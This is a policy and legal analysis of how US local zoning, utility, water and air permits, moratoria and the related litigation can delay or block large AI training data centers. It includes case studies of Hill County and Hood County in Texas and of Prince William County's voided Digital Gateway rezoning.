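# Zoning, Utility and Water Permits as Restraints on Frontier AI Training Sites in the United States

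## What a large AI training site needs, and who can refuse it

Companies train the most capable AI models in large data centers, buildings full of computer servers that need land, a great deal of electricity and, in many designs, water. American law divides control over all three among cities, counties, utilities and state agencies. Any of them can reject or delay a project, although no county, utility commission or water authority licenses AI training itself.

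Local officials now use these powers often. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) counted at least 222 communities in 30 states that had temporarily halted new data centers, solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage by April 2026. Most of the halts concerned data centers. Officials usually act over noise, water, diesel fumes or electricity bills. Whether their refusals could also limit frontier AI training depends first on what a training site needs and who supplies it.

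### The size of current training clusters

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model. A frontier training cluster is a site, or a group of linked sites, with enough AI chips to train the most capable models. These clusters now draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Wiseman (2026), of Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, estimates that one megawatt of continuously available supply serves roughly 400 to 600 homes. At that rate, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would serve about half a million.

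Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, put these three American sites at the top of its list in late November 2026.

| Site | Land clearing began | First computing in operation | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 1,037 MW |
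| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 824 MW |

SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, and OpenAI uses the chips that Oracle owns at Abilene. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to the power figures. The figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives each an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

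The Abilene campus covers 875 acres, and DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives 1,200 acres for New Carlisle. A cluster can fit on much less land. Epoch AI measures Colossus 1, the older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, at about 0.39 square kilometers, or a little under 100 acres.

Developers are building AI training sites quickly, and the sites are getting bigger. New Carlisle and Abilene each went from bare ground to working computers in about 16 months, and Colossus 2, which started beside an existing building, took less than eight. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028. A county that receives an application today may therefore have to judge a site larger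 than any now running.

### One gigawatt, permission by permission

A company that wants to build a 1-gigawatt training site on farmland outside a mid-sized town cannot get the whole project approved by one office. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) is headed "No single agency approves a data center," and the same is true in most states. Many of the reviews run at the same time.

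**Land.** A landowner must agree to sell the company a parcel or an option on one, which is a right to buy it later at an agreed price. If the owner refuses, the company usually looks for another parcel, though it has fewer to choose from if it wants to be near a high-capacity power line or substation.

**Zoning.** A zoning ordinance divides a town or county into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. The approval process depends on how the ordinance treats data centers in the district the company has chosen.

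- In some districts data centers are a use allowed *by right*. Planning staff check the drawings against written standards and approve a project that meets them, with no vote on whether the town wants it. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, part of a toolkit for opponents of data centers, objects that this route prevents a local government from attaching conditions.
- In other districts a data center is a *special use*, which some codes call a special exception or a conditional use. The company applies for a permit for this one project, and a board or the elected governing body can hold a hearing, impose conditions or refuse.
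- Where the district does not allow data centers, as on most farmland, the company needs a *rezoning*: a change in the uses that local law allows on the parcel. The governing body votes on it as a piece of legislation, with wide freedom to say no.

Localities can change which route they use. Harrisonburg, Virginia, withdrew by-right permission for data centers in its industrial zones and now requires a special use permit, while Fairfax County allows them by right in selected industrial and commercial zones, with buffers and size thresholds (National League of Cities, 2025). A refusal under any of the three routes stops the project on that parcel, but the company can redesign it, go to court or try another county.

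Even when officials approve a site, the process can take years. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), an industry chart for Maryland, allows 12 to 24 months for a rezoning, 12 to 18 for the preliminary plan, 6 to 9 for the site plan and 1 or 2 for the building permit. In sequence, those stages take 31 to 53 months, roughly two to three times as long as the builders at New Carlisle and Abilene needed from clearing the land to first operation. Maryland's timetable does not apply everywhere, and a by-right site skips rezoning, the longest stage. But where officials have discretion, a delay of a year or two may hurt a developer nearly as much as a refusal.

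**The utility agreement and grid study.** Most data centers buy their power from the local utility, which has a monopoly in its territory and in return must serve the customers there. The data center company first makes financial commitments to the utility. Engineers at the utility, and at the regional grid operator where there is one, then study whether the power plants and lines can carry the new load in the few hours of the year when demand peaks. If they find a risk to reliability, the customer must wait until someone builds the missing equipment (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, Congressional Research Service, 2026). Grid equipment typically takes several years longer to build than a data center, so a utility seldom refuses outright but instead makes the customer wait. The company may be able to connect sooner if it agrees to slow its computing or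 switch to backup power at peak hours.

**Commission approval.** Each state has a utility commission that regulates utilities' prices and terms of service. The commission usually rules on the contract or tariff (the approved schedule of prices and conditions) under which a utility would serve a data center, rather than on the data center itself. In many states, it also rules on any new power plant. Utah's commission, for example, reviews utilities' contracts with very large customers in a public docket. If a commission rejects the contract, the company still has its land and zoning but must renegotiate or generate its own power.

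Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry count in which a quarter of planned data center capacity would rely on power plants serving the site directly, although only about 2 percent of that announced generation was running by mid-2026. On-site generation can leave the utility commission with little role, and it makes the air permit much more important.

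**Water.** Public water systems supply about 97 percent of the water that American data centers use on site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), so a city or water district usually decides whether to supply a site. In many states a water utility must serve customers in its area if it has the capacity and the water rights, but some states let it decline certain uses. A company that instead draws its own water from wells or a river needs any withdrawal permits that state or local law requires.

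The amount of water at stake depends on the cooling system. In a dry region, the most important measure is consumptive use, meaning water withdrawn and not returned, mostly because it evaporates. The same report cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100-megawatt data center consumes about as much water each day as 2,600 households. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would consume as much as 26,000 households. A developer can choose a system that evaporates little or no water. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least six of the seven American sites of Stargate, the venture building data centers for OpenAI, will use closed-loop cooling, which does not evaporate water. New Carlisle cools its chips with outside air. Such systems tend to cost more or use more electricity. Refusing water to a site is therefore more likely to change its design than to end the project,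 unless the site has no power to spare.

**Building and environmental permits.** Local building and fire officials check the plans against construction codes and can hold up work until the plans comply. State agencies, often applying federal law under delegated authority, issue permits for air pollution, wastewater and storm runoff. Backup generators alone can make a site subject to air regulation, and Wiseman mentions one data center in Loudoun County, Virginia, with 245 of them. In Utah, a draft air permit is open to public comment for at least 30 days, and some projects must first measure the surrounding air, which can add about a year. If an agency denies the air permit, the company cannot lawfully run its generators, and a site that depends on its own gas turbines has no power.

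### Where local governments get the power to refuse

Cities and counties have no authority of their own under the federal Constitution. The states hold the police power, a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare, and they delegate part of it to localities. They delegate power over land use through zoning acts, most of which are based on a model that the US Department of Commerce first printed in 1924 and revised in 1926. The Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* in 1926. The test it set still favors local governments, because courts leave a zoning decision alone if reasonable people could debate whether it serves the public welfare.

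States differ in how much power they delegate to local governments. Under Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers that its state has granted, and courts resolve doubts against it. Bommarito counts about 31 states that apply the rule in some form. Under home rule, a local government has broad authority to act unless the state forbids it. Many states mix the two. Michigan's cities have home rule under the state constitution, while its townships have only the powers that the legislature has given them.

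Whether a local government can pause data center applications depends on the powers its state has granted it. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule strictly, and in 1975 its Supreme Court struck down a Fairfax County freeze on development plans because no statute had authorized one. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully declare a general pause on data center applications, so it took the slower course of ending by-right approval and requiring a special exception. In Michigan, by contrast, 34 communities had paused data centers by April 2026. A state can also withdraw local powers, as West Virginia did for certified data center projects in 2025.

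### Moratoria and permanent bans

A decision on a special use permit or rezoning determines whether a single project can proceed, while two other instruments apply to every project of a given type.

A moratorium is a temporary legal pause on accepting or approving applications so officials can study a new use and write rules for it. The median length in Bommarito's collection is one year. Courts are more likely to uphold a short pause that officials actually use for planning. A permanent ban removes the use from the zoning code, and a locality has to go through the full code-amendment procedure to adopt one.

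A moratorium can lead to a permanent ban. Groton, Connecticut, first paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* presents Groton as a model for other towns. Lordstown, Ohio, where a small Stargate data center is planned, has banned future data centers. Many more places have adopted moratoria than bans, and a moratorium ends in new rules at least as readily as in a ban. A count of moratoria therefore overstates how much land is permanently closed to data centers.

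### Why these restraints are indirect

All of these powers restrain AI training only indirectly. Officials decide about land, electricity or water, and their decisions may stop a model's training as a side effect.

Moratoria also seldom distinguish training from other computing. Bommarito examined the texts of 348 moratoria, most of them on data centers, and found that 58.9 percent did not define the use they halted and only 20.4 percent mentioned AI computing. DeKalb County, Georgia, wrote a definition broad enough to cover both a building that stores a bank's records and one that trains a frontier model. Some localities set a threshold by floor area or power demand. Such thresholds come closer to singling out training clusters, but they also cover large inference sites.

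Officials have little reason to distinguish training from inference, because the same site can do both. Companies can run many jobs there at once and divide it among users, so its purpose may change without any change to the building. The two kinds of work do draw power differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a load that stays near full power for days or months, with sudden drops lasting seconds when the chips wait for one another, whereas demand for inference follows users' daily habits. A utility might require equipment to smooth out those drops, but this would be to protect the grid and would not limit what the company could train.

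Permit refusals and pauses on new applications affect future clusters far more than current ones. A pause does not close a data center that is already operating, and a developer who has won approval or substantially begun building often has a vested right to finish under the old rules. Expansion is more exposed to refusal. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that the campus will more than double its computing capacity by 2028, and a May 2026 air permit filing covers the 14 additional buildings this requires.

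A state law that forbade training itself would have to define the activity, perhaps by the amount of computation that goes into a model. It could then apply to a cluster already in operation as well as one still being planned, and the owner could keep the building open for inference. A county planner can refuse a rezoning on the drawings alone, but inspectors enforcing a training ban would need to know what the chips were doing, which they could not learn from a site plan or an electricity bill. The company could still train in another state, as it can after a local refusal. The law would also raise questions about the state's power over interstate commerce, which zoning votes rarely do.

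## Hill County, Texas: a county moratorium withdrawn after a lawsuit

Rural Hill County, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, appears to be the first Texas county to have paused data center construction. Its commissioners adopted the pause on May 12, 2026. A developer sued on May 27, and the commissioners repealed the pause on June 4 without waiting for a ruling. The dispute was mostly about whether a Texas county has the power to stop a data center, and much less about whether Hill County had good reasons to do so.

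### From the vote to the repeal

Each Texas county has a commissioners court, which is a governing body rather than a court of law. A county judge presides over it and votes alongside four commissioners. The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit news organization, reported that Hill County residents feared noise and heavy use of water and electricity from a 300-acre development near Hillsboro. Members of the county's commissioners court knew little about the projects planned there. County Judge Shane Brassell knew of at least eight, but only by word of mouth, because developers do not have to tell the county their plans.

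The measure, which passed 3-2, stopped new data centers, power plants and large battery projects for up to a year on land outside any city. Before the vote, County Attorney David Holmes warned the members that they risked a lawsuit. According to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), which quotes a recording of the meeting, he also told them, "I don't believe you have the legal authority." Brassell and Commissioner Jim Holcomb both said the measure was illegal but voted for it. Commissioner Scotty Hawkins, who wanted a pause if the county could adopt one lawfully, voted no. Holcomb told The Texas Tribune that he hoped state leaders would take the vote as a plea for help.

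RCM Hill, the developer that sued, had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million preparing Project Aquila, its site in the county. It held contracts to buy more than 800 acres for more than $80 million and planned a data center of 1,235 megawatts, in the same range as the largest AI clusters now running. It was still talking to possible tenants. The day after the vote, it demanded that the county rescind the moratorium by May 20. The county did not, and the company sued in the Waco Division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas. Law360's *RCM Hill, LLC v. Hill County et al* (2026) lists Christopher R. Wolfe as the judge.

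The company's most urgent concern was its place in line for electricity. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main grid, was preparing a one-time study called Batch Zero to allocate capacity to large new customers. To stay in the study, a developer must attest that it holds every discretionary local approval its site requires, or that it needs none. RCM Hill had attested that it needed none, relying on a letter in which Brassell confirmed that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit. The moratorium barred construction unless the county granted a waiver, so the company could no longer make that statement. It expected to miss a July 10 deadline, drop out of the study and lose a year or more. It also had to post a $61.75 million deposit, or $50,000 per megawatt, by July 24. It alleges that lenders and investors lost interest once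 they learned of the moratorium.

Under ERCOT's rule, any unresolved local approval was a reason to remove a project from the study, so a county moratorium of doubtful legality could delay a project of more than a gigawatt.

RCM Hill's complaint has seven counts. In two, the company asks the court to declare that the moratorium exceeded the county's powers and to forbid its enforcement. In four others, it alleges that the county took its property without paying for it and violated due process, bringing each claim under both the federal and Texas constitutions. In the remaining count, it invokes a Texas ban on retroactive laws and laws that impair contracts. RCM Hill leaves the amount of compensation for a judge or jury to decide, but it alleges that the moratorium exposed the county to more than $100 million in liability. News reports described the case as a $100 million suit.

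The commissioners voted unanimously to repeal the moratorium. County leaders cited taxpayers' potential liability, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*. The commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist that requires developers to report expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and to notify nearby residents and local media. Brassell told Goldenstein, a Texas Tribune reporter, that the checklist is based on several state statutes and is more legally secure. He still considered the moratorium a success because some "less desirable" projects had left the county and officials had gained time to learn about others. He did not name the projects, so it is hard to tell how much the pause achieved.

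### Why Texas cities can zone and counties usually cannot

Texas gives cities general zoning authority but gives counties zoning authority only in particular places, such as Padre Island. Elsewhere, Texas courts hold counties to a version of Dillon's Rule. In *State v. Hollins* (2020), the Texas Supreme Court confirmed that a county's powers must come from the state constitution or a statute, either expressly or by necessary implication, which requires more than convenience.

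The closest precedent for Hill County was about solar farms. In 2023 the attorney for Franklin County asked whether its commissioners could lawfully adopt a moratorium on large solar projects. The Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) found no statute that specifically allowed one, and then examined the two sources of authority that the county's supporters had proposed:

- The Transportation Code lets a county build and maintain roads, regulate traffic and set load limits. A county can make a solar developer's trucks obey those rules, but it cannot use them to stop construction that has nothing to do with roads.
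- The Health and Safety Code lets a county "enforce" laws that protect public health. Enforcing a law means applying one that already exists, so this does not let commissioners write a new one.

The office concluded that a court would probably find the moratorium unenforceable where it exceeded these powers. Attorney general opinions do not bind Texas courts, and this one did not address other county powers that nobody had raised. But its reasoning applies almost unchanged to data centers.

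Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, was more optimistic about Hill County's position. He told The Texas Tribune that the state lacks a good test case, and that the county was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and a public health purpose. Those features help show that a pause is reasonable, but *Hollins* requires a statute that authorizes it.

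A Texas city is in a much stronger position than a county because nobody doubts that it can zone. San Marcos, in central Texas, made data centers ineligible under its zoning code in 2026, though Hallas (2026) reported in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* that the city may have to defend the decision. Developers have noticed the difference between cities and counties. The Texas Tribune found that nearly half of the data centers planned in Texas would be in unincorporated areas, compared with 12 percent of existing ones.

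### Hood County and the senator's letter

Hood County, about an hour southwest of Fort Worth, considered a moratorium three months before Hill County did. Its 62,000 residents faced proposals for eight data centers on more than 7,600 acres. One developer's three projects could together draw up to 3 gigawatts.

Hood County also had a better legal argument. A 1999 state law (Local Government Code chapter 231, subchapter K) gives it special powers over development in the watershed that feeds Lake Granbury, and the county already used them to review developers' concept plans. The proposed six-month moratorium cited that law, according to Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?* Commissioner Dave Eagle, a lawyer, argued that the county could pause industrial projects that threatened the watershed. No court has decided whether the law allows this.

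The commissioners first voted on a moratorium in early February 2026. The Texas Tribune reported that eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney disclosed a letter from state senator Paul Bettencourt to Ken Paxton, the state attorney general. Bettencourt, who chairs the senate committee on local government, wrote that HB 2559, a 2025 state law on development moratoria, did not permit such a pause. The Dallas Observer quoted him encouraging Paxton to "investigate any counties" that adopted one. The commissioners rejected the moratorium 3-2.

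The letter had no legal force. A single senator cannot forbid a county to act, and Paxton had not said what he would do. But the letter made a distant risk look immediate, because a commissioner who voted yes might bring in the state's lawyers as well as a developer's. Eagle said the timing was no coincidence, and the Tribune reported that support in the room collapsed. But the letter may not have decided the outcome. Two members of the five-member court, County Judge Ron Massingill and Commissioner Kevin Andrews, had already argued that the county had little authority and could not afford the lawsuits, so one more vote was enough to defeat the measure.

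Hood County commissioners rejected a second moratorium on February 24 and asked Paxton for a formal opinion on their authority, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium, seeks attorney general's opinion* (2026). The Texas Secretary of State published notice of that request and a similar one from Delta County, and invited legal briefs on both by late March. On August 11, the commissioners had the senator's warning but still no opinion from Paxton. That day, *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026) reported that Paxton's US Senate campaign had received at least $448,000 from data center executives and political action committees. The contributions do not show why the opinion was taking so long.

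They turned to narrower measures. In March they voted unanimously to require more detail about water, energy and drainage in concept plans, and they cut the share of a property that buildings and paving could cover from 50 percent to 10 percent. Matt Long, who helped write the rules, admitted that they were meant to be strict enough to keep data centers out, and three disputes followed.

| Project | What the county did | What the developer did | Latest development |
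|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Spunky, 862 acres | Revoked its approval of the concept plan, 3-2, after a local utility board denied the project water | Sued to block the decision and sought at least $250,000 | Pending in June 2026 |
| Projects Red and Yellow, 677 acres | Delayed votes twice and told the developers to meet the new rules first | Sued over the delay | Apparently the suit that a judge dismissed in July 2026 |
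| Comanche Circle, 2,100 acres | Approved the concept plan with conditions | Wrote that the county could not require a concept plan at all | No suit reported by June 2026 |

The dismissal of the Hood County lawsuit is the clearest judicial result in either county. Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reported in *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* that the judge's decision let the county continue reviewing two projects. The decision did not establish that the county could ultimately refuse them.

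State politics may also be shifting. *Abbott wants to prohibit building of data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods* (Ardary, 2026) reported that Governor Greg Abbott called for such a ban at a campaign stop on June 30. Only the legislature can grant counties new powers, and its next regular session is in 2027.

### Federal constitutional claims against a moratorium

A developer could bring RCM Hill's federal claims against a moratorium in any state, including one where counties clearly have zoning power.

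The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can also count as a taking, called a **regulatory taking**, if it restricts the use of property severely enough. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), owners have been able to bring this claim in federal court without suing in state court first.

The Supreme Court has two main tests for whether a regulation is a taking. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) applies when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land. Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state barred him from building any permanent house on them. The Court held that such a regulation is a taking unless property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) applies when some beneficial use remains. The city had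 refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, and the Court found no taking after weighing the economic effect on the owner, the interference with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

A temporary ban on all building is not automatically a taking under *Lucas*. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court voted 6-3 to reject landowners' argument that two moratoria, which had stopped development around Lake Tahoe for a total of 32 months, were *Lucas* takings for as long as they lasted. Land under a temporary ban keeps much of its value because buyers know the ban will end, so courts must apply the *Penn Central* factors instead. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, which gives local governments a good reason to choose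 a year or less, as Hill County did.

RCM Hill pleaded claims under both tests. Its own figures are a problem for the *Lucas* claim, because it reports that the county appraises most of the site as farmland at $7,100 an acre. The company answers that its property was the right to buy the land at about $100,000 an acre, and that this right is worth less than nothing if it cannot build a data center. A court may be reluctant to accept that argument, because it would let a buyer turn any restriction into a total loss by agreeing to a high enough price.

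Under *Penn Central*, the company's best evidence is Brassell's letter, which gave it some reason to expect the county would not interfere. But the moratorium lasted 23 days, and the county repealed it five weeks before the July 10 deadline. The company also emphasizes that officials knew they were acting unlawfully. This may help less than it seems to, because the Supreme Court explained in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005) that the Takings Clause secures payment when otherwise proper government action takes property. If the county had no power to adopt the moratorium, the natural remedy is to strike it down.

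The Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause protects owners against arbitrary regulation as well as unfair procedure. Courts still judge arbitrariness by *Euclid*'s deferential "fairly debatable" standard, which concern about water supplies or emergency services will nearly always meet. RCM Hill argues that Hill County's case is different because officials voted for a measure they had just called illegal, which it says shocks the conscience. But federal courts have generally held that a local government's violation of state law is not by itself a violation of the Constitution.

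RCM Hill also complains that it had no meaningful chance to be heard. A government must usually give an owner an individual hearing before it decides that owner's case, for example by revoking a permit, but it does not have to give one to everyone affected by a general law. A countywide moratorium looks much more like a general law.

A developer can argue that a moratorium violates equal protection by singling out data centers while other heavy users of water and power keep building. Courts ask only whether the distinction has a rational basis, and the size of the new electrical loads provides one. RCM Hill complained of unequal treatment in its takings argument but did not bring an equal protection claim.

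A single owner can also sue as a "class of one." In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot easement from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Court let her claim proceed. She had to show that the village intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position, without a rational reason. If a moratorium stops every data center, a developer has nobody to compare itself with. The claim becomes more plausible if officials exempt one project and hold up another much like it.

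### Authority, procedure and vested rights

Developers usually do better by challenging the legal authority or procedure behind a moratorium than by disputing its merits. A moratorium is void if no statute authorizes it or if officials skipped a required notice, hearing or planning commission review, even if the reasons for it are excellent. A win on these grounds may bring no money, but it removes the moratorium, which is often what a developer most needs. Before the vote, Hill County's own attorney had endorsed the argument that the county lacked authority, which is by far the strongest part of RCM Hill's case.

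Vested rights can protect a developer even from a valid moratorium. In most states, a developer acquires them by obtaining a valid permit and then building or spending substantially in good faith. Texas is more generous and generally applies the rules in force when the developer first applied for a permit. RCM Hill does not clearly meet either rule. It had not begun construction, and because Hill County required no building permit, it had no county application to establish which rules applied. The company relies on its land contracts, its grid studies and the county judge's letter. Hood County's demand that Projects Red and Yellow meet its new rules raises a more ordinary vested-rights question, which depends on whether the developers filed their plans before the March changes.

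Other disputes from 2026 have not produced a constitutional victory for a developer either. A federal court in Tennessee dismissed one suit without prejudice, which leaves the merits undecided and allows the plaintiff to file again. The $30 million claim against DeKalb County is only a demand, and a court could award a different amount or nothing. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney, who is the county's own legal adviser, declared a moratorium invalid. There, as in Hill County, the most damaging objection came from inside the government. The state's attorney's opinion is not a court ruling, but if commissioners ignore it, a developer gains useful evidence.

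### What makes a moratorium defensible

Many local governments draft moratoria badly, which makes it easier for developers to challenge them in court. Most of the 348 moratorium texts that Bommarito analyzed did not define the use they stopped, and 77 percent contained no exemptions. Fewer than one in four included the legislative findings that courts expect, a written statement of the problem and of why a pause is necessary. The texts, which include moratoria on solar, wind and battery projects, come from about 4,400 documents that Bommarito collected with AI-assisted research agents. The figures do not show how often courts strike down moratoria, and a town with a vague moratorium may never face a developer willing to sue.

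Bommarito offers a 13-section model ordinance to fill these gaps. Read with the case law, his findings suggest what a careful local government would do:

- Name the statute that authorizes the pause, and follow its rules on notice and hearings.
- Record evidence of a specific local problem, such as a well field near its limit.
- Define the use by floor area or electrical load, so that a small office server room does not fall under the ban.
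- Exempt projects that already have approval, and offer a hardship waiver with written standards and a deadline for the decision.
- Set an end date, preferably within a year, and use the time to write new rules.

Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* also advises cities to check for state laws that override local land use rules and to consider the Takings Clause.

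Hill County met some of these standards. Its pause had an end date, and its supporters gave plausible reasons for a study. The pause also allowed waivers, although RCM Hill complains that the text included no standards or timetable for granting them. But the company's main objection was that the county had identified no statute authorizing the pause, and better drafting could not have fixed that. When a commissioners court member asked whether changes to the text would make the measure legal, Holmes replied that they could revise it however they wanted.

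### A $100 million claim against a small county

RCM Hill would probably recover far less than $100 million even if it won. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a government must pay for a temporary taking even if it later withdraws the regulation, but the payment covers the period of the taking. Courts often base it on rent or a market return. An 8 percent annual return on the entire $80 million purchase price would come to about $400,000 for 23 days. RCM Hill would ask for more, arguing that the moratorium drove away lenders and tenants, but it would have to prove that those losses continued after the repeal.

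Commissioners deciding whether to fight cannot count on the lower figure. Hill County had about 36,000 residents at the 2020 census, so a $100 million judgment would come to roughly $2,800 per resident. The county's ordinary business involves much smaller sums. At their June 9 meeting, according to Lakelander's *federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026), the commissioners approved a switch of waste contractors that would save $462.57 a month and discussed whether county offices should share a car wash plan. A long federal case would be a noticeable expense for a county of that size even if it won. If it lost a federal civil rights claim, it could also have to pay the company's legal fees.

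RCM Hill named the three members who voted yes as defendants, and on the federal due process count it sued them both personally and in their official roles. The company concedes that they may have legislative immunity, which usually protects local officials from damages over a legislative vote. Even so, a part-time politician might reasonably hesitate to cast a vote that could get them sued. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that supports limits on data centers, called the suit a "bullying tactic" in *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County*. That description fits the $100 million figure better than it fits the claim about the county's authority, where it is unfair because the county's own lawyer had anticipated the claim.

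A moratorium can threaten developers with costs too. RCM Hill says that its financing talks suffered as soon as it disclosed the moratorium, and K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026), a law firm's review of the case, treats public opposition as a major risk for data center development. A developer with several possible sites may choose another county rather than sue. RCM Hill was less free to leave because its place in the Batch Zero study was tied to that site.

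Repealing the moratorium removed most of the reason for a court order against enforcing it, but the claim for past losses survived. Holmes told the commissioners on June 9 that the county had hoped for a quick dismissal, but that RCM Hill had given no sign of dropping the suit.

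## Prince William County, Virginia: residents challenge an approval in court

Prince William County, Virginia, outside Washington, D.C., approved an enormous data center campus, and people living nearby sued. They won because the county had not properly advertised a public hearing, and no court ruled on whether the campus belonged there. The developers gave up the project in 2026.

### The Digital Gateway and the December 2023 vote

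The Prince William Digital Gateway would have put 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres of rural land beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two Civil War battles. QTS and Compass Datacenters each planned to develop part of it. With more than 22 million square feet of buildings, it would have been the largest data center campus in the world, according to InsideNoVa's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026). Environmental groups opposed to the project warned that it would need 3 gigawatts of electricity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Developer Drops Plans to Build World's Largest Data Center Campus* (2026). American Battlefield Trust, another opponent, gives a figure of up to 9 gigawatts in *A Win for Historic Manassas Battlefield and Nearby Residents*. Even 3 gigawatts is more than twice what the computing equipment at Colossus 2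 draws.

QTS and Compass planned the campus for data centers in general. Tenants could have trained AI models there, run finished ones or stored company records. Losing the campus removed a possible site for a frontier training cluster, but no one had built or announced one there.

In November 2022 the county changed its comprehensive plan, the long-range document that guides zoning decisions, to accommodate the project. Nearly 100 landowners agreed to sell, but many other residents objected. In 2023 the chair of the county board, Ann Wheeler, who supported the project, lost a primary election to Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed it and took office in January 2024.

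In November 2023 the county's planning commission recommended that the board reject the three rezonings the developers needed. The board opened a hearing on December 12 and listened to 17 hours of public comment. Twenty-seven hours after the meeting began, on the afternoon of December 13, it approved the rezonings 4-3, with one abstention (Boleman 2026, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*).

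### Three advertisements that broke the rules

Under Virginia law, a local board cannot adopt a zoning change until it has advertised the hearing in a newspaper. In December 2023, the law required notices in two successive weeks, the first no more than 14 days before the vote. State and county rules together also required at least six days between the two notices and at least five between the second notice and the hearing. Each notice had to list where readers could examine the proposal.

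The county planned to advertise in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5, but the first advertisement never ran. Circuit Judge Kimberly Irving later found that the board's clerk had failed to confirm the order. Advertisements ran on December 2, 5 and 9, but no two met both timing rules.

| Advertisements | Days between them (at least 6 required) | Days from the second to the hearing (at least 5 required) |
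|---|---|---|
| November 28 and December 5, as planned | 7 | 7 |
| December 2 and 5 | 3 | 7 |
| December 5 and 9 | 4 | 3 |
| December 2 and 9 | 7 | 3 |

The county also did not make the text of the proposals available until December 7, after the first two advertisements had run.

Nearly two weeks before the vote, County Attorney Michelle Robl warned the board of a "significant risk" of a legal challenge, according to Potomac Local News' *Judge Refuses to Stay Ruling Voiding Prince William Digital Gateway Rezonings*. The board could have postponed the hearing. Once the text was available, advertisements on December 9 and 16 would apparently have allowed a valid vote as early as December 21, still before Jefferson took office.

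The county relied on a clause that excuses a locality when it sends a correct and timely notice and the newspaper fails to publish it. The Court of Appeals of Virginia held that the clause applies only when the newspaper is at fault. The county also argued that it was enough to tell residents where the proposal's text would eventually be available. The court disagreed because this would let a board withhold a proposal until the day before the hearing.

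### Why a notice defect voids a rezoning

A rezoning adopted without the required notice is *void ab initio*, or void from the beginning, so the land keeps its old zoning and a developer cannot build under the new one. The rule follows from the limits on local power, because the state does not let a county rezone until the county has given notice.

Virginia courts have applied this rule for decades. *The Albemarle County Land Use Law Handbook* (Kamptner, 2022) cites a 1983 case in which a town could not skip notice and hearings even for an emergency zoning measure. In a 1993 case, a city's ordinance was void because the city had held one public hearing instead of two.

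Any resident with standing can challenge a defective newspaper advertisement for a public hearing, even if they spoke at the hearing, as many of the Prince William residents did. Under Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2204. Advertisement of plans, ordinances, etc*, people who take part in a proceeding cannot later complain that they did not receive a required letter. But the Court of Appeals held that this rule does not excuse a defective newspaper advertisement, which is meant for the whole public.

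Developers' main protection is that anyone challenging a decision over defective notice must sue within 30 days. The American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, and nine residents sued on January 12, 2024, the thirtieth day after the vote.

The legislature has since relaxed the timing rules. By July 2026, the first notice could appear up to 28 days before the meeting, and the law no longer set a minimum gap between the two notices. The advertisements of December 2 and 5 would have met these timing rules, but they would probably still have been invalid because residents could not yet read the proposals.

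### Which neighbors can sue

A plaintiff also needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute. In Virginia, someone who does not own the rezoned land must own or occupy property close to it and describe a particular harm, actual or potential, that the general public does not share.

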